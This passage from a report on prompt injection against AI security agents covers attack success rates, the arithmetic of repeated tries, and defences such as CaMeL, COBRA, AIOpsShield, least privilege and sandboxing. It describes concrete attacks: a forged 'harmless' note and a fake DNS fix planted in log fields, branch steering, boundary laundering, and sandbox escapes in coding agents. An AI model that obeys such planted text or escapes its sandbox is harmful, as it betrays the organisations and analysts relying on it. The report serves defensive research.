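Automation has also reduced the skill needed to carry out an attack. OpenAI reports that, on a copy of the contest Dziemian and colleagues describe, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. A company relying on the human tests alone would have thought GPT-5.1 fairly safe. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, but Tenet produced a working attack with only two ordinary AI sessions.

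The AI companies' main answer in 2026 has been to train their models against adaptive attackers. This has helped, as the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% for OpenAI's models suggests. But the attacker still moves second, studying the model after the company has trained it. Within months of Opus 5's near-perfect results, wunderwuzzi reported running code through its auto mode in most of a small number of attempts. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 reports better resistance to injection than Sonnet 4.6 had, yet AI Now's text for Sonnet 4.6 worked unchanged on the newer model. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

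An attacker who writes to a company's logs rarely sees the agent's verdict, but can test the attack privately on the same product or model and send the target only the final version. The attack's chance of success then depends on how many private tests the attacker runs, which the target can't see or limit.

### A hundred cheap tries

An attacker who can't rehearse can simply try many times. Suppose each planted text has a 1% chance of working and the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that a single try fails is 0.99, so the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is therefore

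1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

After 300 tries, the chance of success is about 95%. On the same assumption, even Astra's 0.21% against GPT-Red would give an attacker a 19% chance over 100 tries and an 88% chance over 1,000.

Writing to a log is among the easiest ways to make repeated attempts, since a script can send thousands of failing or blocked requests in an hour. The email trial was more cumbersome. Its 6,000 messages used $500 of model time, which the target would pay for if the attacker were an outsider, and the volume of mail led Google to suspend the account.

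Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against that model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts in a Gray Swan test.

| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The prediction, which assumes that attempts are independent, is close for ten attempts but far too high for 100. The gap is even larger for Opus 4.6 in its graphical interface, where a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Independent attempts would have reached a 78.6% success rate by the eighth try, but the attackers needed 200 tries to reach it.

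The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each try succeeds 2% of the time against half of all agents and never against the other half. The average is still 1% per try, but 100 tries succeed against only 43% of agents, because repetition doesn't help against the second half. The same applies to payloads. A model that has refused a payload once will usually refuse it again, as GPT-4o did with one of Shah's, so 100 copies of one payload are far less likely to succeed than 100 different ones.

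With logs, an agent may also retrieve many of the attacker's entries together, which makes them one try instead of many. In Emerging Evaluations Project's test, repeated entries made the attack less likely to work. But an attacker who gets any feedback will improve, so later tries will be better than earlier ones and the formula will give too low a figure.

Each try also gives the defender a chance to notice the attack. Suppose a model reports 72% of planted texts, the share that Sonnet 4.6 detected in LogJack, and obeys another 1%, and that the defender shuts the attacker out after the first report. Even with unlimited tries, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being reported is 1 in 73, or about 1.4%. If the model reports only 5% of the texts, the chance rises to 1 in 6.

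This calculation is also too simple, because an attacker can switch to another network address, and the texts most likely to work are probably the ones a model is least likely to report. But it shows that defenders can benefit a good deal from acting on failed injections. If an agent silently ignores one, the attacker can try again with no consequences.

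## Architectures that separate instructions from evidence

Training and filters make planted text less likely to work, but the agent still reads that text while it has access to its tools. Another group of defences changes the software around the model, so that some actions stay impossible even if the text deceives the model completely. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with how programmers overcame SQL injection, which was by fixing the command's structure in advance rather than getting better at recognising hostile input. A language model can't enforce such a structure itself, so other software has to.

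### One model reads and another acts

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted data and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them and carries out the tool calls.

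The quarantined model's results are hard to use safely because its summary of a hostile email may repeat the hostile instruction. The privileged model must therefore never read them. Instead, the controller stores each email and each result under a name and gives the privileged model only the name. To summarise an email, the privileged model has the controller fetch it and store it as VAR1. It then requests a summary of VAR1 from the quarantined model. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and, on the privileged model's command, shows it to the user.

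Willison allows one exception, for a quarantined model that must choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it on, because a single word such as "harmless" can't carry a new instruction. A triage agent depends on this exception, since its main product is a label. But the controller can't check that the label is correct.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad", mainly because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. Like a trained ranking of sources, the design fails if an analyst pastes a suspicious log entry into the chat.

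### Plans made before the data arrives

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, including the dual-model design, based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Each pattern achieves this by making the agent less flexible.

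| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of several preset actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each item and gives a restricted answer, and another step combines the answers | Change the answer about its own item |
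| Dual model | A privileged model handles the quarantined model's results only by name | Change the stored results |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Change the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the context once the model has acted on it | Influence the answer from inside the retrieved data |

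Suppose a user tells an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. Before opening the calendar, the assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to the boss's address. Text planted in a calendar entry therefore can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change the body of the email.

The map-reduce pattern suits alert triage fairly well. If a separate model reads each alert, a planted entry can corrupt the verdict on its own alert but not on the others. A single wrong verdict matters more in triage, though, than in the invoice search that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use to illustrate the pattern. They consider it a small loss if a malicious file is wrongly marked as an invoice, since the attacker could have achieved the same thing by submitting a real one. An intruder whose attack is marked harmless gains something that a harmless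 request would never have provided.

Investigations are harder to plan in advance than triage. An analyst who finds an odd login looks next at the machine involved, and what turns up there determines the next step. A planner can prepare branches for the likely findings but not for all of them. Pasquini and colleagues similarly consider incident response too open-ended for most defences that rely on policies or expected behaviour.

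A model may need to see some of the data before it can write even a simple log search. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, a system in which a model writes code to extract information from logs. The model sees sample lines to learn the log's format, and an attacker may have written some of them. The paper acknowledges that a crafted line could lead the model to write code that passes the safety checks but returns wrong results. Sieve resembles the code-then-execute pattern, except that untrusted text can influence the program while the model is writing it.

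### Recording where each value came from

A fixed plan controls which tools the agent calls but not the values it passes to them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains this flaw with an example from Google DeepMind's CaMeL paper. A user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans to read the notes, extract the address and send the document. Text planted in the notes then makes the quarantined model extract the attacker's address instead, so the document goes to the attacker even though the plan runs exactly as written.

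CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks provenance to prevent this. It works in four steps:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program, written in a restricted version of the Python language. It sees only the request and descriptions of the tools.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. Where the program has to extract something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and stores the answer as a variable.
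3. The interpreter tags every variable with its sources and with the people who may read it. A variable computed from others inherits their tags, so the address from the notes carries the notes' tag.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the operator's rules. A rule might allow an email only to a trusted address and require the user's approval for any other.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes this approach as combining two older ideas. Separation of duty stops an attacker from controlling which steps run, and information-flow control labels data by origin and keeps it out of sensitive places. *CaMeLoT* (2026), one of CaMeL's successors, makes the same division between the dual-model split, which protects the plan, and the tags, which protect the data that flows through it.

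The tags are reliable only if the first labels are correct, and people or their software must assign them. Narisetty and colleagues found this step under-specified in every system they surveyed. In a firewall log, the rule number should count as trusted and the User-Agent field as untrusted, although both arrive in one record. If a parser labels the whole record as trusted, the interpreter will enforce its rules correctly but treat the User-Agent field as trusted. According to Narisetty and colleagues, FIDES, a similar system, treats unlabeled values as trusted. Treating them as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work.

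Tags can also miss information that leaks through which branch of the plan runs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a case in which a secret note contains either 0 or 1. Planted text makes the quarantined model return that digit, and the plan takes a different branch for each value. An outsider who can tell which branch ran learns the secret, even though it was never passed to a tool. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two leaks of this general kind.

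### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

CaMeL's main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with hundreds of planted attacks. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. An undefended agent completed 84%, and CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as that agent.

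CaMeL's threat model excludes attacks that affect only text, such as those that produce a misleading summary of a poisoned document. This matters for a SOC because an incident report that omitted an intrusion or contained an invented source address would not count against the perfect score.

The loss may also be larger than seven percentage points. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on a different benchmark, in which several agents share multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One reason is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. The researchers had to add a full description of every tool's output format, and a SOC would have to do the same for each product that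 sends it logs.

Stronger models lose less with CaMeL, but they also have less to gain from it on these tests. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attack cases in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this probably reflects the weakness of the benchmark's attacks, not immunity to better ones. The case for CaMeL rests on future attacks, since its interpreter will block a forbidden call however persuasive the text is.

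That argument needs to be tested by attackers who know the defence. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have tested designs like CaMeL mostly on fixed sets of attacks, the method that made filters look stronger than they were. They ran a small adaptive test on Progent, which checks each tool call against rules. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a text written to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks, because the disguise meant to fool Progent may also have made the text less persuasive to the agent. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

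### One alert through three designs

Suppose a firewall blocks a request and raises alert 4127. The attacker has filled the request's User-Agent field with a fake report that the company's DNS record needs changing, followed by a forged note that the alert is harmless. The operator has told the AI agent to close the alert if it is harmless, and otherwise to block the sender's address and notify an analyst.

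A single agent reads its instructions and the attacker's text together, so the only safeguard is the model's resistance to commands in that text. If the agent can change DNS settings, as Cursor could in Tenet's demonstration, it might make a change the attacker asked for and then close the alert as harmless.

In a two-model design, the privileged model has the controller fetch the alert and asks the quarantined model to label it. The quarantined model reads the fake report but can't change DNS records. Only the privileged model can do that, and it never reads the report. This protects the DNS record, but the quarantined model may still label the alert "harmless". If it does, the controller accepts the label and the privileged model closes the alert.

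The design has another weakness if the quarantined model also has to supply the sender's address. The attacker could leave out the forged note, let the quarantined model label the alert malicious, and plant the address of one of the company's own servers. The privileged model would then block that server, even though the address never appears in its input.

In a CaMeL-style design, the privileged model would write a program like this one:

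```
alert = get_alert(4127)
verdict = quarantined_model("Label this alert", alert,
                            choices=["harmless", "malicious"])
if verdict == "harmless":
    close_alert(4127)
else:
    block_address(alert.source_address)
    notify_analyst(4127)
```

The program contains no DNS change, so the interpreter will never make one. The program takes the sender's address directly from the field that the firewall filled in, and the operator can add a rule that any address to be blocked must come from that field. If the privileged model had written a worse program that got the address from the quarantined model, the answer would carry the tag of everything the quarantined model had read, and the rule would stop the call.

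| Design | DNS change | Blocking an innocent server | False "harmless" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Two models | Prevented | Possible if the quarantined model supplies the address | Possible |
| CaMeL-style program | Prevented | Prevented by a provenance rule | Possible |

The first column depends on how specific the operator's instructions are. If an analyst types "look at this alert and fix whatever is wrong", nobody can list the right actions before reading the alert. The plan would need a step that applies the recommended fix, so the agent could apply one that the attacker wrote. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks of this kind the deepest open problem for these designs. Agents that repair systems face this problem constantly, so a false remedy is harder to exclude than an unrelated command.

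### Why the verdict stays open to deception

Let r be the operator's request and e the evidence, including whatever the attacker wrote. A design that plans in advance produces the plan

p = f(r).

The evidence does not appear on the right-hand side, so no change in e can change p. If p contains no DNS change, nothing the attacker writes can add one. The verdict is different:

v = g(e).

The evidence has to appear in this formula, because a verdict that came out the same for all evidence would be useless. The attacker wrote part of e and can therefore try to change v. Finally, the system takes the action that the plan assigns to that verdict:

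x = p(v).

The attacker can't add to the plan's possible actions but may be able to choose among them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* analyses dual-model agents with machine-checked definitions and finds the same limit. Planted content "can only make an answer wrong, and the Plan then uses that answer", which may be enough for an attacker in triage.

A provenance rule can't fix this weakness without giving up automation. The operator could forbid the interpreter from closing any alert whose verdict depends on untrusted data. But the quarantined model has read the User-Agent field, so its verdict always carries that field's tag, and the system would never close such an alert automatically. If the operator allows the interpreter to close these alerts, the attacker's text can cause it to do so. The tags are useful because they make this choice explicit, but the operator still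 has to decide.

Experiments support this reasoning. Even when Pandey and Bhujang limited a model without tools to fixed labels, forged claims of authority suppressed a third of the malicious entries. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a similar pattern in alert triage, where fixed instructions failed but plausible cover stories in attacker-controlled fields succeeded. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) reports that planted text could still hijack newer models, including gpt-6-luna and Kimi-K3, in programs that act on a classifier's most probable label. A check on the model's confidence did not reliably prevent this. The tasks in that paper involved news articles and film reviews, so the exact rates would be a poor guide to those in a SOC.

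### Choosing among permitted actions

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) introduced the term "branch steering" for attacks in which the attacker chooses which of a plan's existing branches the agent follows. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. These agents can't know in advance what a web page will look like, so their plans need many branches, and each one gives an attacker another path to target.

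Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. Their 74 attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent, which decides each step as it goes, and 87.8% of the time against the adapted version of CaMeL. Planning in advance therefore gave almost no protection against these attacks. The researchers designed them to exploit branches and values, so the result doesn't mean that CaMeL is useless.

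Their own system, COBRA, attaches limits to every branch before the agent sees any untrusted data. A branch for paying a supplier might allow one website, one kind of request and one account number. Other software then checks each outgoing request against the limits for the active branch. None of 199 attacks succeeded, and on the same benchmark COBRA kept 97% of the adapted CaMeL's performance on ordinary tasks.

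The drop in task completion was much larger when COBRA was compared with an unrestricted agent. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of 361 computer tasks as an ordinary agent but only 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. The limits can also be wrong, because a model writes them. When the researchers checked 30 sets of limits by hand, one was too strict and another allowed an unauthorised operation.

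Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that COBRA's checks do not establish whether a branch's condition is true. For alert 4127, the limits could ensure that the "harmless" branch closes only that alert and leaves the detection rules alone, but not that the alert is harmless. When permission for an action depends on a fact that only untrusted data can establish, COBRA is designed to consult the user before it commits to a plan. This works for an occasional payment, but in a SOC nearly every alert raises such a question, so analysts would again have to review most of the queue themselves.

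The security agent that Koutidis and colleagues built also limits which actions the model can choose without ensuring that it chooses correctly. Its model picks from a short list of responses, as in the action-selector pattern, but it also reads the attacker's text. In a live test with 54 injected alerts, the model proposed 41 actions. It correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times for password guessing, including on an alert that contained an injection. Four times, it proposed blocking an address when it should have proposed disabling a valid account that an intruder was misusing. The remaining proposal was to stop a process, but the model named the wrong target. The system's checks would have rejected that target because its format was wrong, but the four mistaken blocks were valid choices from the list. A person would still have had to approve every action.

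### Untrusted text that becomes an instruction

In Tenet's Sentry demonstration, one agent repeated an attacker's fix and a second agent trusted it. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that this can happen even when every agent runs CaMeL. They built a system in which an orchestrator agent directed one agent that read a database and another that sent messages. A user asked for a summary of job applicants for a colleague on Slack, and an attacker had planted an instruction in the database.

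The first two agents behaved correctly. Their privileged models never received the planted text, and their programs did not change. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that request as the user's own instruction, so its privileged model read the planted text and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

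The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and data that the receiving agent's privileged model can handle only by name. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and provenance tags stay attached to the data as it moves between agents. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

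The drop from 0.2% to zero is small, and two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of the average without CaMeL. The demonstration is better evidence for multi-CaMeL than the averages are. A SOC whose triage agent reports to a response agent could use the same separation, so that the response agent never receives a finding copied from a log as an instruction. The finding could still be false, and multi-CaMeL still allows branch steering.

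### Few signs of deployment

Adoption seems to lag behind the research. Archestra, which makes an AI agent platform, argues for the dual-model pattern in its product. There seems to be no first-hand public account of a SOC running CaMeL or one of its successors.

Part of the reason may be the work involved. According to Narisetty and colleagues, a company has to rewrite an agent to use CaMeL but can place Progent between an existing agent and its tools. A buyer of a commercial security agent usually can't rewrite it, so the vendor would have to adopt the design, accept the loss of flexibility and let customers write rules that fit their own systems.

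### Removing the attacker's text

Pasquini and colleagues propose AIOpsShield as a defence against AIOpsDoom. It removes outsiders' text from the telemetry before any model reads it, rather than separating the model that reads from the model that acts.

The defender first has to find out where outsiders can write. AIOpsShield explores the application with AIOpsDoom's crawler and fuzzer, but sends a harmless marker string instead of an attack. Any log, metric or trace that contains the marker has an attacker-controlled field. For each such entry, a language model writes a pattern that splits it into labelled parts, and AIOpsShield flags the part containing the marker as untrusted. AIOpsShield tests each pattern on entries filled with random characters and returns any that fail to the model for correction. This stage uses no text from real visitors, so an outsider can't influence the patterns.

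When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield matches each entry against the patterns and replaces the untrusted parts with placeholders such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see that fifty failed logins used one username. The original logs remain unchanged for people to read.

The three test applications needed 84, 132 and 12 patterns. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded. That result is partly due to the test design, because the same fuzzer found the fields and delivered the attacks, so any field it missed would also have gone unattacked. The researchers reply that defenders know their own source code and can add entry points by hand, whereas an attacker usually has to guess. That is a real advantage, but they did not test the defense against someone looking for a field the patterns don't cover.

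They also checked whether AIOpsShield impaired the agent's normal work. With no attack present, an agent running on GPT-4.1 tried 12 fault-finding and repair tasks, three times each with AIOpsShield and three times each without it. It succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with AIOpsShield and 18 of 36 without it. The agent never solved five of the tasks in either condition, so only 21 of the 36 runs could have shown a drop in performance.

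### When the removed text is the evidence

AIOpsShield is based on the premise that text from users rarely helps to diagnose a fault. The 12 tasks covered only two kinds of fault, a missing database user and a wrong network port. Neither has anything to do with what users typed, so the tasks tested the premise where it was most likely to hold. Pasquini and colleagues leave security operations to future work.

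The premise fails there for many alerts. The evidence has two parts, the trusted fields t and the outsiders' text u, so an ordinary agent's verdict is

v = g(t, u).

AIOpsShield replaces text that an attacker could have written with placeholders, so the agent's verdict depends on the remaining data and on which values repeat. An attacker can no longer use that text to argue for a false verdict, but the agent also loses any evidence that only the text contained.

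How much information the agent loses when placeholders replace untrusted text depends on the attack. Password guessing remains easy to recognise, since the number of failures, their times and the senders' addresses are all in trusted fields. In an attack on a website's database, the attack is the text in the web address, which the placeholder hides. If the firewall recognised the attack, the agent can still identify its type from the rule number. If no rule matched, the agent sees only an ordinary request with a placeholder in it. Almost nothing would remain for the agent to judge in a malware sample or in a phishing report, where the outsider wrote the subject, the sender's display name and the message.

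Even in the AIOpsDoom experiments, users' text was sometimes useful. When the agent recognised standard prompt injections as malicious, it also proposed countermeasures. With AIOpsShield, the agent would have seen only placeholders. The tool therefore removes the best sign of an attack along with the attack, unless other software raises an alarm about the original text.

*Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) proposes such an alarm. Its filters send every injection attempt they catch back to the log store as a structured record, so analysts can see it on their usual screen. However, a forged approval that looked like an ordinary note might still get past the filters. A SOC could therefore use AIOpsShield for alerts about failing servers, where outsiders' text seldom explains the fault, but for phishing and malware it needs an agent that reads what the attacker wrote.

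## Permissions, sandboxes and human approval

Attackers will sometimes deceive an agent by planting text it has to read, and what they gain then depends on what the agent can do. At Datadog, limited permissions kept the damage small even after an attacker's command had run.

### Least privilege

Least privilege is the security principle that each person or program should have only the access its job requires. Software usually gets access through an account, and each system it connects to checks requests against that account's permissions. If a triage agent's account can read the firewall's records but not change its settings, the firewall will reject any change the agent requests, regardless of what led to the request.

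Reading data and making changes need separate accounts, held by different agents. In Tenet's main demonstration, separate connections for the two gave no protection because Cursor held both.

Narrow tools help too. A general tool for running commands lets an agent do anything its account allows, while a tool that lists scheduled tasks only lets it list them. Velociraptor divides its work into ready-made routines, and each of Nakajima's three exploit scenarios depended on a routine that ran Windows commands, ran Linux commands, or sent data to OpenAI's service. Velociraptor's investigator role blocks those routines, which stops all three scenarios. It can't stop the hiding or misleading attacks, because they only require the agent to read the scheduled tasks and write a report, which any investigator must do.

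The agent also shouldn't have access to passwords or keys. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment contains. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI supplies secrets while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts. A security agent can't work exactly this way, because it needs to log in to other systems throughout an investigation. But the software that carries out its tool calls can hold the keys, so the model can request a search without receiving the key.

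### The Rule of Two

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

The worst attacks need all three properties, because the attacker's text has to reach the agent, the agent has to have access to something valuable, and it then has to do something that benefits the attacker. Meta accepts that some jobs require all three, but says an agent doing such a job should not run autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable check.

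| Security agent | Properties | What the rule requires | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only labels alerts | A, and B if alerts contain private data | No further limits, if nothing acts on the label automatically | Cause a false label |
| Queries sensitive systems | A and B | No changes and no outside communication | Corrupt the findings |
| Queries systems and changes settings | A, B and C | Supervision, or separate sessions | Corrupt the findings and mislead the supervisor |

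The labelling agent is harder to classify when a playbook closes alerts based on its labels. The agent itself changes nothing, but together with the playbook it changes the state of a sensitive system. If the two count as one system, that system has all three properties and needs the supervision that the customer bought the agent to avoid. Counting them as one is safer, because the attacker's text can cause the playbook to close the alert either way.

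The agent that queries systems is difficult to secure because it communicates with outside services. Analysts routinely use such services to look up suspicious addresses, but an agent that can fetch any web address can leak stolen data by including it in the address. The forensic agent that Breitinger and colleagues tested contacted an address it had found in a planted note. For a travel assistant, Meta suggests allowing only addresses that come from trusted sources, not ones the agent has constructed. A SOC could similarly restrict lookups to a few threat databases.

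The agent that also changes settings could be split into one agent that investigates and another, in a fresh session, that makes the changes. This works only if the second agent receives information that ordinary software can check, such as the name of a permitted action and an address from a trusted field. If it reads the first agent's report, it may also read the attacker's text, as happened when Sentry's agent passed a planted fix to Cursor. The second agent would then still have property A.

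Meta considers misinformation in an agent's answers a less serious outcome and does not claim that the rule prevents it. An agent can therefore follow the rule and still return the false "harmless" verdict that an intruder wants.

### What a sandbox restricts

An agent that tests a software library has to run unfamiliar code, so its operator can't limit it to a short list of narrow tools. Instead, a sandbox limits what the code can reach. The operating system enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model's judgment.

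Codex's default limits on files and network access also apply to every program that Codex starts, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. On Linux, Codex uses Bubblewrap, which limits which files a program can see, and seccomp, which filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the core of the operating system. Some project folders stay read-only, including the one that holds the settings for Git, the program that tracks changes to the code. Otherwise, a hostile program could alter settings that later affect what runs outside the sandbox.

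The default limits restrict writing more than reading. OpenAI offers a setting that makes chosen files, such as local secrets, unreadable. Without it, a hostile program might be able to read those files, although it could not send them over the network.

A sandbox on the developer's machine also can't contain changes made elsewhere, such as the DNS change in Tenet's demonstration. Codex always requires approval before it calls an outside tool that its maker has labelled as destructive, but this helps only if the label is correct.

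### The dispute over Friendly Fire

The AI Now Institute argues that a sandbox can't reliably contain an attack like Friendly Fire. Once a hostile program is running, it can identify the sandbox and exploit a flaw to escape. The institute cites two such flaws in Claude Code.

NVD's *CVE-2026-39861* describes an escape that used a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. A program inside the sandbox could create a link to a location outside the project. When Claude Code, which ran outside the sandbox, later wrote to the link, it changed the file at that location. NVD's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes the other flaw, in which a program could create a settings file that had been missing when Claude Code started. After a restart, commands in that file ran outside the sandbox.

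Anthropic had fixed these flaws in versions 2.1.64 and 2.1.2, and the earliest version that AI Now attacked was 2.1.116, so neither flaw would have let the Friendly Fire program escape the sandbox. They are still fair evidence that sandboxes can be escaped, and researchers have kept finding more flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), dated about two weeks after Friendly Fire, describes another escape from Claude Code's sandbox that began with a malicious repository containing planted text. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven bypasses in four coding agents. Most of the bypasses relied on a trusted program outside the sandbox using something the agent had written.

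Daniel Vaughan argues that Codex's default settings block most of the attack. With the network off, the hostile program can't open a reverse shell, download more code or send data out. File restrictions keep it from changing anything outside the project. Vaughan also says Codex proposes each command by default, so the developer would see the security script before it ran.

OpenAI's documentation supports the claims about the network and files but contradicts the one about approval. Vaughan calls the default approval policy "suggest", but OpenAI lists no policy by that name. The default is "on-request", under which Codex asks for approval only when a command needs to go beyond the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give the same defaults. AI Now's script could therefore have started without Codex asking for approval. To see such commands before they run, a developer has to choose the stricter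 "untrusted" policy or the read-only mode.

Codex recommends starting with automatic commands in a folder under version control (where a program such as Git tracks changes) and with read-only mode in any other folder. A developer who copied a library with Git would probably be advised to allow automatic commands, while one who unpacked the same library from a downloaded archive might be advised to use read-only mode.

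Vaughan is also wrong that Codex's sandbox has had no comparable published flaws. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59532*, early versions could allow writing in a folder chosen by the model. A deceived model could therefore have written outside the folder it was supposed to be confined to, although network access was still blocked. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.39.0, long before version 0.142.4, which AI Now tested. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes an escape through malicious JavaScript in a repository. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour but replied that the vulnerability was not in the default product.

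If the defaults work as documented, Vaughan is right that the hostile program would run but couldn't contact the attacker without a second flaw that let it out of the sandbox. AI Now is right that such flaws exist, but needing one makes the attack much harder, especially since vendors usually fix known flaws. This defence of Codex does not apply to Claude Code, where the sandbox is optional.

Neither side has published the test that would settle the matter for Codex, which is to run the harmless public version under the default settings and check whether it can reach the network or write outside the project.

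OpenAI does not seem to consider automatic approval sufficient by itself. Its *Running Codex safely* describes an internal setup that uses auto-review but also requires the sandbox. Codex can reach expected internet destinations but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

### What people approve

Vaughan expects that a developer who has to approve every command might still let the security script through when reviewing dozens of them. Anthropic's experiment supports this: paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, but their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

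An approval step this weak removes little of the risk. If planted text gets an agent to propose a dangerous command in 10% of attempts and reviewers catch 13.6% of those commands, the attack still succeeds in 8.6% of attempts. If they catch 5%, it succeeds in 9.5%.

The testers were not security analysts and were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone protecting a real system. But Claude Code's actual users approve 97% of prompts. Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The rules people write to avoid prompts are more worrying. By June 2026, 43% of Claude Code's active terminal users had rules allowing, for example, any Python command, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing any command. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had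 done the same.

Prompts can also fail people who read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of the reports, users had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt did not give users enough information. For instance, a prompt to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. A prompt to run AI Now's security script would have had the same problem.

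People are more likely to object to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger, but a plan at least shows them what the agent intends to do.

### Analysts and automation bias

In a SOC, analysts are often asked to approve a verdict. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount contradictory information. In an experiment the report describes, 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct an error when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Checking a triage agent's verdict always takes extra effort, because the analyst has to open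 the original records.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a different pattern. Members of the US Military Academy at West Point and of the general public identified aircraft with the help of AI advice. One group followed wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the other 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. This shows that people don't always defer to AI, but it is only mildly reassuring for a SOC, because the participants could check the advice directly by comparing the aircraft with a guide. An analyst who distrusts a correct warning can also let an intruder through.

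The aircraft experiment also measured only errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes these from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the automated aid did not flag. An attack that keeps an intrusion out of a summary relies on errors of omission.

There is less evidence from security analysts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes earlier research with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by a model alone often omitted critical details or contained inaccuracies. Summaries that analysts wrote with a model's help could take less effort and be more readable and consistent. These findings are a good reason to involve a person, but the errors were the model's own, and no attacker was trying to hide them. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a qualitative study of 25 people who work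 in SOCs, identifies over-reliance on models as a central concern. It reports practitioners' views and does not measure how often they miss errors.

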